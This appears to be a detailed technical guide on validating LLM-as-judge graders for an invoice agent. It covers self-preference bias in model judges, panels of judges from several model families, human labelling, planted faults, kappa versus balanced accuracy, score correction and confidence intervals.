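*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on work that had no writing style to recognise. Ten models each chose 20 items from a list of 200 story ingredients, such as events and characters, without writing any stories, and repeated the task 30 times. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

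Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each quality. A simple classifier could name the source of a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance, so some traces of authorship remained, but the judges apparently did not respond to them.

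The researchers then labelled each selection, sometimes falsely, as the judge's own or as the work of "another language model". A selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, and the true author made no measurable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. In a repeat with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered the scores for feasibility.

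These results suggest that a coordinator should write "grade this spreadsheet" rather than "check the spreadsheet you made". This wording can't hide who made the spreadsheet if the model grades it in the same conversation, because the history shows that the model did the work. Chae and colleagues tested only explicit labels, so the effect of such a history could be larger or smaller.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. The models came from four developers and included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote a full answer to every question, then ranked all eight answers to each question with the names hidden and the order randomised.

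For each answer, the researchers calculated:

Rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means the judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The average bias was 1.22 places out of a possible 7. All eight judges favoured their own answers, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

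Counting a judge's votes for itself would have been a misleading measure of its bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also put them near the top, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above just 18.8% of competitors, which was still higher than the other judges ranked them. Raw scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

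Hiding the names did not reduce the bias. On 200 of the questions, the bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names visible. The judges were probably responding to features of the answers themselves, such as their style or kinds of evidence. A judge may also favour a certain treatment, recommend it in its own answer and then rank answers higher for recommending it.

The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so a judge that disagrees with the other seven may sometimes be right. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because all eight judges moved their own answers up, and they can't all be right about the same ranking.

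The "own" label raised scores in Chae's study, while visible names slightly reduced self-preference in the medical one. This is possibly because "your own selection" identifies the author directly, whereas a judge may not connect a model name with itself. The tasks were also very different. The company should hide authorship because doing so takes almost no effort, but it shouldn't rely on this to make a grader impartial.

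### Choosing graders for the invoice agent

The most reliable protection is to have a script run every test that a computer can run, so that the model grades only questions that need judgement, such as whether a note is helpful. All 128 of GPT-5's false passes on its own programs were on tests that a script could have run.

For those questions, the grader should come from a different model family than the agent. If the company is comparing an agent built on Claude with one built on GPT, a model from a third family should grade both. Using a GPT grader for the Claude agent and a Claude grader for the GPT agent would avoid self-preference, but any difference in strictness between the graders would look like a difference between the agents.

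If the company has access only to Claude and GPT, it can have both models grade both agents. Suppose Claude gives the Claude agent a pass rate of 82% and the GPT agent 76%, while GPT gives them 77% and 83%. Each grader scores its own family's agent higher, so neither result is a sound basis for the choice. The result is more convincing if both graders score the same agent higher.

A panel of judges from several model families can reduce the bias further. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five judges, one each from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, where the bias was already small, no judge's reduction was clear enough to rule out chance.

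GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so each false pass also needed votes from at least two judges from other families. The remaining ratio of 4.2 is therefore due in good part to mistakes that other models also miss. The judges made some of the same errors even on criteria that every model's output had failed. Models from different developers may learn from similar data or from one another's outputs, so choosing a judge from another developer doesn't guarantee independent judgement.

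Repeated votes by one judge can't replace a panel, because they repeat its self-preference and its other consistent errors. A panel of five costs about five times as much as one grader, since the company's 300 runs would need 1,500 gradings. Two accurate graders from model families other than the agent's are probably a better use of the money than five that include models from the agent's own family or much weaker models.

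Breaking a comparison into parts may help when the company has to use a related judge. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by asking judges to compare answers on separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict. Ansari and colleagues saw almost no benefit from giving judges five criteria. On a smaller set of questions, the average bias was 1.22 places with the criteria and 1.26 without them. The two results may differ because Ansari's judges could ignore the criteria when they chose the final ranking.

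With two graders, the company's accountant can focus on the runs where the graders disagree. If there are 30 of these among the 300 runs, the accountant reads those 30 without knowing which model produced the output or how each grader scored it. Several disagreements over the same assertion suggest that its wording is unclear. The accountant should also read a random sample of the runs that both graders passed, because two models can miss the same error.

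## Testing the graders against known answers

When two graders disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. When they agree, both may be wrong. To measure how often a grader errs, the invoice company needs outputs whose correct verdict it already knows. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Grade a correct output, an empty one and a plausible wrong one. The first must pass and the other two must fail.
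2. Have people label a sample of real outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts, then calculate sensitivity and specificity separately.
3. Plant faults in correct runs, and check that the grader fails the faulty runs but still passes the originals.
4. Compare a version of the agent with itself. Neither side should win consistently.
5. Repeat the tests whenever the grader's model, its prompt or the kind of output changes.

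Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach evaluation to engineers, write in their hamel.dev guide *AI Evals* that a script that checks a condition directly doesn't need human labels. Skipping the labels is safe only if the test cases cover every rule in the script, since Wei and colleagues found that many of their scripts gave wrong verdicts before being repaired.

### Outputs with an obvious verdict

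The reference solution, empty attempt and near misses that an author prepares for each task also test its grader. A wrong output that includes all the data is worth adding too. On τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that printed all the data passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks, slightly more than an agent that did nothing. For the invoice agent, such an output would be a note that lists every number on the invoice. A grader that only checks for the correct total would pass it.

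The company can also keep the output and reverse the assertion. If a spreadsheet passes "each total includes tax", it must fail "each total excludes tax". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is not the similarly titled MT-Bench study, tried this on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma wrote the answers and 32.2% when Llama did. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites, but that is unlikely to explain failures in more than two-thirds of cases.

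### Labels from people who haven't seen the verdicts

Real outputs contain mistakes that nobody thought to invent, so the company also needs its accountant to label some. *Validate Evaluator*, a skill that Husain and Shankar published in 2026, calls for about 50 good and 50 failing outputs for each kind of failure. Between 10% and 20% of them can serve as examples in the grader's prompt. The team uses another 40% to 45% to improve the prompt and keeps the rest for a single final test. Without that last group, a team that rewrites its prompt twenty times may end up with a grader that works well on the outputs used to improve it but worse on new ones.

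The skill's target is sensitivity and specificity above 90%, with 80% as the minimum. A set of 100 labels is too small to confirm that a grader meets this target, because the final test will contain only about 20 failing outputs. If the grader catches 18 of them, its measured specificity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. *AI Evals* gives better advice, which is to label 100 to 200 outputs and put 30 to 50 passing and 30 to 50 failing outputs in the final test where possible. With 50 failing outputs, a grader that catches 45 still has an interval of 79% to 96%.

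If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, a random sample of 100 runs will contain only about 10 failures. The company can find more in customer complaints, runs of older versions and tasks that are hard for the agent. It shouldn't collect them from the runs the grader failed, because that sample leaves out every false pass, so the measured specificity will be 100%.

The accountant should label the outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators agreed with a model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara found a similar effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), where 410 paid annotators labelled themes in quotations from community discussions. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster, and changed their labels enough to make the model look significantly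 more accurate when the researchers scored it against them.

Those tasks were subjective, so the effect is probably larger when people judge the helpfulness of a note than when they check an invoice total. But a team can easily introduce it by accident. Potato's *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment* describes an optional mode that shows the judge's verdict beside the person's label during annotation. This mode may help a team discuss disagreements, but it should be off while the team measures them.

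### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest way to compare the grader with the accountant is to count how often they agree. But when most outputs are good, that figure makes a lenient grader look more accurate than it is, as Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* also warns.

Suppose the accountant labels 100 spreadsheets and finds 90 good and 10 bad. Each of the three graders in this table agrees with the accountant on 90 of the 100.

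| Grader | Good outputs it passes | Failing outputs it fails | Agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Passes everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| Lenient | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90% | 0.24 | 59% |
| Strict | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 0.62 | 94% |

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each gave out passes and fails at random, at their usual rates:

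*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The lenient grader passes 88 good spreadsheets and 8 bad ones, or 96% in total, while the accountant passes 90%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass a spreadsheet 86.4% of the time (0.90 × 0.96) and both would fail it 0.4% of the time (0.10 × 0.04), for an expected agreement of 86.8%. They actually agree on 90% of the spreadsheets, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or 0.24.

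Correcting for chance agreement can lower a judge's score substantially. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common failures are. A grader with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a kappa of 0.75 if half the outputs are good, but only 0.55 if 95% are good. *AdversaBench* (2026) traces this problem to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) avoids kappa for this reason and reports alternatives such as PABAK, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus one. PABAK wouldn't help the invoice company, because it gives all three graders in the table the same score of 0.80.

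*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against using kappa to choose a grader when the true labels are known, because kappa only measures whether two labellers are consistent. Balanced accuracy measures whether the grader is right and, unlike kappa, doesn't depend on how common failures are. The company should still look at sensitivity and specificity separately, because too many false passes mean that the grader's prompt needs a firmer definition of failure, while too many false fails mean that it needs a clearer account of what is acceptable. *Validate Evaluator* sensibly reserves kappa for comparing two human annotators.

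### When the human labels are wrong

People make mistakes when they label, and they also change their minds about what counts as good. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners tried a tool that writes assertions while its user grades outputs. The outputs were well-known names extracted from tweets. Five practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries were proper nouns.

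Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover those criteria by grading. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The study was small and each session was short, so the criteria might have settled with more time. The researchers doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them.

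If the accountant's standard shifts halfway through, the first 50 labels follow one rule and the last 50 another, and no grader can match both. Husain and Shankar later advised, in *AI Evals*, reading and annotating at least 30 runs before asking an AI agent to suggest failures, and looking at some examples before writing the detailed rubric. When a rule changes, the team should relabel every output the change affects.

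Husain and Shankar also prefer a single trusted expert to a group, because this avoids disagreements between labellers. But if the expert mislabels an output, the grader can be marked wrong when it is right. A second accountant could independently label 20 to 50 of the same outputs, and kappa between the two would show how clear the criterion is. Even the two groups who labelled RuVerBench disagreed on about one case in ten.

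If the accountant rechecks only the outputs where the grader disagreed, they will find real mistakes, but each correction will move the labels towards the grader, so the measured accuracy can only rise. The accountant should also recheck a random sample of the outputs on which they agreed, without knowing whether the grader had agreed with the original label on any given output.

### Planting faults in correct runs

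A planted fault doesn't need a human label because the tester knows exactly what is wrong with the run. The tester also has the same run without the fault. For example, the company could take a correct invoice trial and remove only the ledger search.

Mohammadi tested five judges in this way on a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. The agent is a fixed script that verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or passes the case to a person, and then replies. A program edits one step of a correct run and replays the new sequence, so the tool results are still real. The desk's software will issue a refund even if nobody checked eligibility, as a real payment system might. The test set has 400 runs, 100 of them clean and 50 with each of six faults.

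One judge is a program with eight rules. Three others use Qwen2.5 14B. The first of these reads only the request and the final reply, the second checks every step, and the third takes the majority result of three such step-by-step checks. The last judge uses Llama 3.1 8B and also checks every step. The table compares the first two Qwen judges on each fault.

| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Faults that the reply-only judge flags | Its paired discrimination | Faults that the step-checking judge flags |
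|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Looks up the order twice and never reads the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Issues a refund without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | No | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Stops before finishing the task | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% |

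The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge received the same text for a faulty run as for its clean original and could not have detected these faults. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, and it flagged the originals just as often.

*Paired discrimination* removes this false credit:

Paired discrimination = share of faulty runs that the judge flags − share of their clean originals that it flags

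Paired discrimination is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that can't distinguish a faulty run from its original, however many runs it flags. The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, so its score on each fault equals the share of faults it flagged.

The reply-only judge's catch rate for each fault depends on the kind of run in which that fault can occur. The judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The last two faults in the first group can occur only when the agent issues a refund. Because the judge often flags refunds even when they are correct, these two faults look easier to catch than the first two.

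### Comparing the five judges

In this table, a pass is the positive case. Mohammadi counts a fault as positive, so the paper's "recall", the share of failing outputs that the judge fails, is this table's specificity, and the paper's "specificity" is this table's sensitivity. Husain and Shankar use "positive" to mean an error in *AI Evals* and a pass in *Validate Evaluator*. A team should check which convention a source uses before copying its target.

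| Judge | Specificity (faulty runs it flags) | Sensitivity (clean runs it passes) | Paired discrimination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight rules | 66.7% | 100% | +0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reply only | 61.3% | 67% | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, every step | 85.7% | 100% | +0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, every step, three votes | 84.3% | 99% | +0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, every step | 99.0% | 0% | −0.01 |

Anyone who looked only at sensitivity would choose Llama, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. It made some use of the runs' content, since it named the correct faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. However, it couldn't recognise a run without a fault, at least with this prompt.

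Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from the reply-only judge's detection rate overstates how well it tells faulty runs from clean ones. The judge flagged 61.3% of faulty runs and 33% of clean ones, a difference of 28 points. Its paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with a clean run of the same case, is only 16 points. The gap arises mainly because many of the planted faults are in refund cases, where this judge often flags correct runs too.

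Sorting the faults by severity doesn't remove the problem either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing action, and 45% of those that didn't affect the result. After pairing, these figures fell to 39 and 5 points.

The step-checking judge had both more evidence and a different instruction, so Mohammadi ran another experiment to separate their effects. The judge's paired discrimination on the four hidden faults was 0.69 when it could see every step but was told to assess only the reply, and 1.00 when it was told to check each step. The company should therefore tell its grader how to use the transcript as well as supplying it.

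The invented promises show why a tester should plant each fault in several forms. Mohammadi used four different sentences, each containing an invented promise. The step-checking judge caught the promise of a voucher 8 times out of 8, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. If the test had used only the voucher, the judge would have seemed perfect at catching invented promises.

These figures describe two small models in one simulated environment, and larger models may do much better. Planted faults are also simpler than real ones, since each changes a single step while a real mistake often leads to others. Mohammadi let Qwen run the support desk in 60 further cases, and the rule checker found faults in 13, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, though it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same session. In the seven it missed,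 the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. Qwen was both agent and judge here, which may have caused the judge to miss more faults.

### False alarms when faults are rare

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but 100 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent. The 95% interval for the rate runs from zero to 3.6%. At 3.6%, the judge would still have about a 2.5% chance of raising no false alarms in 100 runs (0.964^100).

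That small uncertainty matters a great deal when most runs are good. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 runs are faulty. The judge catches 85.7% of them, or nearly 43. At a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, it also flags about 34 of the 950 good runs, so only about 55% of its alarms are right. In general, if *f* is the share of faulty runs:

Share of alarms that are right = *f* × specificity / (*f* × specificity + (1 − *f*) × (1 − sensitivity))

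In Mohammadi's test set, where three-quarters of the runs are faulty, about 99% of the same judge's alarms would be correct. At a 5% fault rate, only 9% of the reply-only judge's alarms would be correct, so a person investigating them would probably soon stop checking.

To be confident that 90% of alarms are right at that fault rate, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. Showing this takes roughly 740 clean runs with no false alarms. The invoice company can easily collect that many for assertions about totals, because a script can confirm that a spreadsheet is correct. For assertions about whether a note is helpful, an accountant would have to read every note. It may be more practical to treat an alarm as a reason to check again than as a final verdict.

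The good runs should also come from real agents. Mohammadi wrote an extra rule that required the steps to follow the exact order in the script. It raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs, because they all follow that script, but it flagged 27 of the 47 real runs that the original rules had passed. Some of those runs had skipped a check and may have deserved the flag, while others had only repeated a step.

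### Comparing a version with itself

The tests so far check the grader on single outputs. To check whether its whole pipeline compares two versions fairly, the company can enter the old instructions as both versions, then run the executors, graders and comparators as usual. The outputs will differ because an agent's work varies between trials, but neither side is better. If one side keeps winning, something in the pipeline is causing it.

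A win in a single test is weak evidence because it can happen by chance. If 50 comparisons each produce a winner and each side is equally likely to win, one side or the other will get at least 33 wins about 3% of the time. The company should repeat a suspicious result with new trials, and treat it as an artefact if the same side wins again.

To find the cause, the company can swap one thing at a time. If swapping the outputs' positions changes which set wins, the comparator favours a position. If the advantage stays with whichever runs started first, the machines or the model service may have been slower later. The company should also test folder names separately, since skill-creator's grader can see them. It can put one set of outputs in `with_skill` and the other in `without_skill`, even though both came from the same instructions. If `with_skill` consistently scored higher, that would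 mean the grader is rewarding the name.

This test can't show that the grader is accurate. A grader that passes everything will give the same score to two identical versions and to two very different ones. The company needs the planted faults to rule out such a grader.

### After a change of model, prompt or output

A grader's test results apply only to the version tested. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) examined what happens when a team replaces a judge with its next version. They used old and new versions of three open models to score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompts.

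Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially built test set, but the difference on ordinary proposals was too small to be sure of. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. If a team selecting the top 30% by score had switched to it, 59% of the selection would have changed, mostly because ties had replaced a real ranking.

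Mistral's written explanations did not reveal that its scores varied too little. The explanations were specific to each proposal, and the model still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones when the researchers asked it to list defects without giving a score. Rewording the prompt restored part of the variation in its scores. The model could also still tell good from bad on a set of code reviews.

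Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all the scores have moved in the same direction but their order hasn't changed, the team can adjust the scale. If the order has changed more than it varied between runs of the old judge, the team must rescore the earlier outputs with the new judge. If most outputs now get the same score, the team shouldn't use the new judge. They argue that about 200 calls on examples of known quality are enough to tell these cases apart. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, although the rule then gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

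A pass-or-fail grader needs a simpler check. The company can keep the accountant's labelled outputs and run the new grader on them before using it to grade anything else. That would expose a grader that had started to pass everything, however convincing its explanations.

*Validate Evaluator* advises teams to name the exact version of the model, because providers update models without notice, and to repeat the validation after any change to the model or prompt. Teams may also need to repeat it after a change to the software that serves the model. Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and prompt, but with a newer version of that software and a slightly different answer format, and 111 of the 400 verdicts changed. The format made no difference to the verdicts when tested separately. The share of hidden faults the judge flagged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while its paired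 discrimination on them stayed at zero.

A grader also needs new tests for each new kind of output. In Norman and colleagues' ranking of 21 judges by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the judge must pick the answer people prefer, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where it must pick the correct answer. If the invoice company starts using its grader on contracts, it will learn little from the old figures for spreadsheets.

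The labelled outputs can also help explain a drop in the agent's pass rate. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell a change in the judge, such as a switch to a smaller model or a stricter prompt, from a change in the system under test. The invoice company can start by regrading its stored spreadsheets, which haven't changed. If the grader now fails more of them than before, at least part of the drop comes from the grader. If its verdicts are the same, the company should look at the agent, its tools and the new invoices.

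## Turning verdicts into a score with error bars

The share of runs that a grader passes differs from the share that are good. Once the invoice company has measured its grader's sensitivity and specificity on labelled outputs, it can estimate this difference and correct the score. It can also estimate how much the corrected score might change with other tasks, trials or labels.

### How grading errors change a pass rate

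A grader's passes include the good outputs it recognises and the failing outputs it misses:

Observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 60% of the agent's spreadsheets are good, and the grader has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its correct passes make up 57% of all spreadsheets (0.60 × 0.95) and its false passes another 8% (0.40 × 0.20), so the observed pass rate is 65%.

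The company sees the 65% and wants to know the 60%. Rearranging the formula gives:

True pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

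The direction of the error depends on how good the agent is. This grader's two kinds of mistake cancel out when 80% of spreadsheets are good. The measured rate is too high below that point and too low above it, so an agent with a true rate of 95% would score about 91%. Grading errors also shrink differences between versions, multiplying them by the denominator, known as Youden's *J*. Here *J* is 0.75, so a real gain of 8 points appears as 6.

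### When the grader is more lenient with one version

Suppose the new instructions make the spreadsheets look more polished but no more accurate. The true rate is still 60%, but the grader misses some mistakes because of the polish, and its specificity on these outputs falls to 70%. False passes now make up 12% of all spreadsheets, so the observed rate rises by 4 points to 69% without any real improvement.

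Correcting both scores with the old version's error rates increases the false gain to 5.3 points, because the new version's corrected rate becomes (0.69 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or 65.3%. The correction is right only if it uses the new version's own specificity of 70%. The company therefore has to measure the grader's error rates separately for each version it compares.

Labelling outputs from only one version and reusing the error rates for others would take less work. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The grader, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key gave the true result. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

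| Subject | True lead | Lead in the raw verdicts | Lead after correcting both with Qwen's error rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |

In engineering, as in the invoice example, the grader's specificity differed between the models, at 64% on Gemma's answers and 80% on Qwen's. In biology the main problem was sensitivity, which was 75% for Gemma and 99% for Qwen and made Gemma, the better model, look much worse. The 95% interval for the corrected biology result ran from −49 to −19 points, so the whole interval favoured the wrong model. In law the raw result was right only by luck, since the grader overrated both models by nearly 40 points.

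Fiedler recommends checking whether *J* differs between the models before sharing error rates between them, but that check can miss a difference in specificity. In engineering, Gemma had lower specificity but slightly higher sensitivity, so the difference in *J* was small enough to be due to chance. The difference in specificity alone was statistically clear, so a team should compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

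Graders' error rates can also vary between agents in less expected ways. In the smartphone tests by Wang and colleagues, graders based on Qwen were an estimated 8.8 points less likely to pass a failed run if the agent was also based on Qwen.

### Why three trials are not three tasks

Even with a perfect grader, the score would depend on which tasks the company chose and how the agent behaved in each trial. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench*, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A comparison based on a single run of each model could have put either one far ahead.

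Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from all those the agent might face. With *n* tasks and *K* trials of each:

Variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + average variance between trials of one task / *K*) / *n*

The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Extra trials reduce only the second term. They make the estimate for these 50 tasks more precise, but they don't measure how the agent would handle invoices from a supplier that wasn't included in the tests.

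In Miller's example, the agent's chance of success on a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the average variance between trials is 1/6. For 50 tasks, this gives:

| Trials per task | 95% interval |
|---|---:|
| 1 | ±13.9 points |
| 3 | ±10.3 points |
| Unlimited | ±8.0 points |

If the company counted three trials of each of 50 tasks as 150 independent results, it would also calculate ±8.0 points, a precision it could reach on these tasks only with unlimited trials. The correct method is to average the three trials into one score per task, then calculate the standard error from the 50 scores. The same method works for pass^3 if it is calculated for each task first.

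Tasks can be related to one another too. If ten of the 50 tasks use invoices from one supplier, an agent that misreads that layout may fail all ten. Miller recommends a *clustered* standard error, which adds up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

Clustered standard error = √(sum over groups of (sum of deviations in the group)²) / *n*

When the tasks in a group tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations add up and the interval widens. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in ten languages.

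Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce variation between trials, because it changes the agent under test. That change can be large. With one scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at a temperature of 1.0 and only 20.4% at 0.

### Comparing versions task by task

Some invoices are hard for both versions of the agent. If the company compares only the two overall pass rates, this shared difficulty adds noise to both. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the scores task by task. If the old version passes one of three trials on a task and the new version passes two, the difference for that task is +0.33. The company averages the 50 differences and uses their standard deviation *s*:

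95% interval = average difference ± 1.96 × *s* / √*n*

With 50 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.35, the interval is about 10 points either way, so the apparent gain of 4 points could easily be chance. If each version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.37 across tasks, comparing the overall rates without pairing would widen the interval to nearly 15 points either way.

Planning a test requires a larger margin, because a real 10-point gain would produce an interval that excludes zero only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size *δ*, the company needs roughly:

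*n* = 7.85 × *s*² / *δ*²

An evaluation with 50 tasks can reliably detect only a gain of about 14 points. Detecting a 5-point gain would take about 385 tasks. Miller's example gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference, but it uses a variance of 1/9, while its stated assumptions give 1/12. Using 1/12 reduces the number to about 727.

The company can also run more trials on the tasks it has. If trials vary as much as in Miller's example, most of the 0.35 comes from differences between trials. Ten trials per version on the same 50 tasks would narrow the interval to ±5.9 points. Dividing the same 1,000 runs among 167 tasks, with three trials per version on each, would narrow it to ±5.3 but would require writing 117 new tasks.

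Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that about 9 runs of each agent are enough to detect a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 runs for a 1-point gain. Each run covers all 500 problems, and the calculation considers only variation between runs. These runs can therefore establish that one agent is better on those 500 problems, but not that it would be better on a different 500. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tests each pairing 52 times on a single coding task. This design measures the variation between trials well, but it can't measure the variation between tasks.

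Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many evaluations are too small for this. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Intervals for paired and clustered results had the same problem. The failure is most obvious when an agent passes all 20 tasks in an evaluation. The standard formula then gives 100% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single score, runs from 84% to 100%.

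The company's interval of 10 points is therefore probably slightly too narrow. For comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible pass rates and update it with the results. They also find that the popular *bootstrap* method gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples. The bootstrap draws tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. It is more defensible in Wang and colleagues' study, which had 289 tasks and kept all the runs of a task together in each draw.

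A narrow interval doesn't correct for a biased grader. With 1,200 tasks, the company could measure its false gain of 4 points to within 2 points either way and confidently conclude that the new version is better. The interval is also valid only if the company chose the two versions before seeing their scores, because the highest-scoring of several versions will usually look better than it is.

### Adding the uncertainty in the human labels

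Correcting the score removes the bias but widens the interval, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If the accountant has labelled *m*₁ good outputs and *m*₀ failing ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate approximately as:

Variance = [*V* + (1 − *θ*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) / *m*₀ + *θ*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*) / *m*₁] / *J*²

Here *θ* is the corrected pass rate, *Se* is the sensitivity, *Sp* is the specificity and *V* is the variance of the observed pass rate. Lee and colleagues calculate *V* from independent outputs, so a team with repeated trials should use the variance between task averages instead.

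Suppose the standard error of the observed 65% is 5 points, and the accountant has labelled 50 good and 50 failing spreadsheets. The uncorrected interval is ±9.8 points. Dividing by *J* widens it to ±13.1, and the uncertainty from having so few labels widens it to ±15.1. More graded runs alone could not shrink it below ±7.6.

Comparing two versions requires labels for both. With 50 good and 50 failing outputs labelled from each version, the corrected difference is uncertain by about 12 points either way from the labels alone, so the company can't show that the new version is better. It also can't show that the grader has become more lenient, because the measured drop in specificity from 80% to 70% would have an interval of about 17 points either way. Detecting such a drop 80% of the time would take about 290 labelled failures per version. A check that finds no significant difference is therefore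 poor evidence that the error rates are the same.

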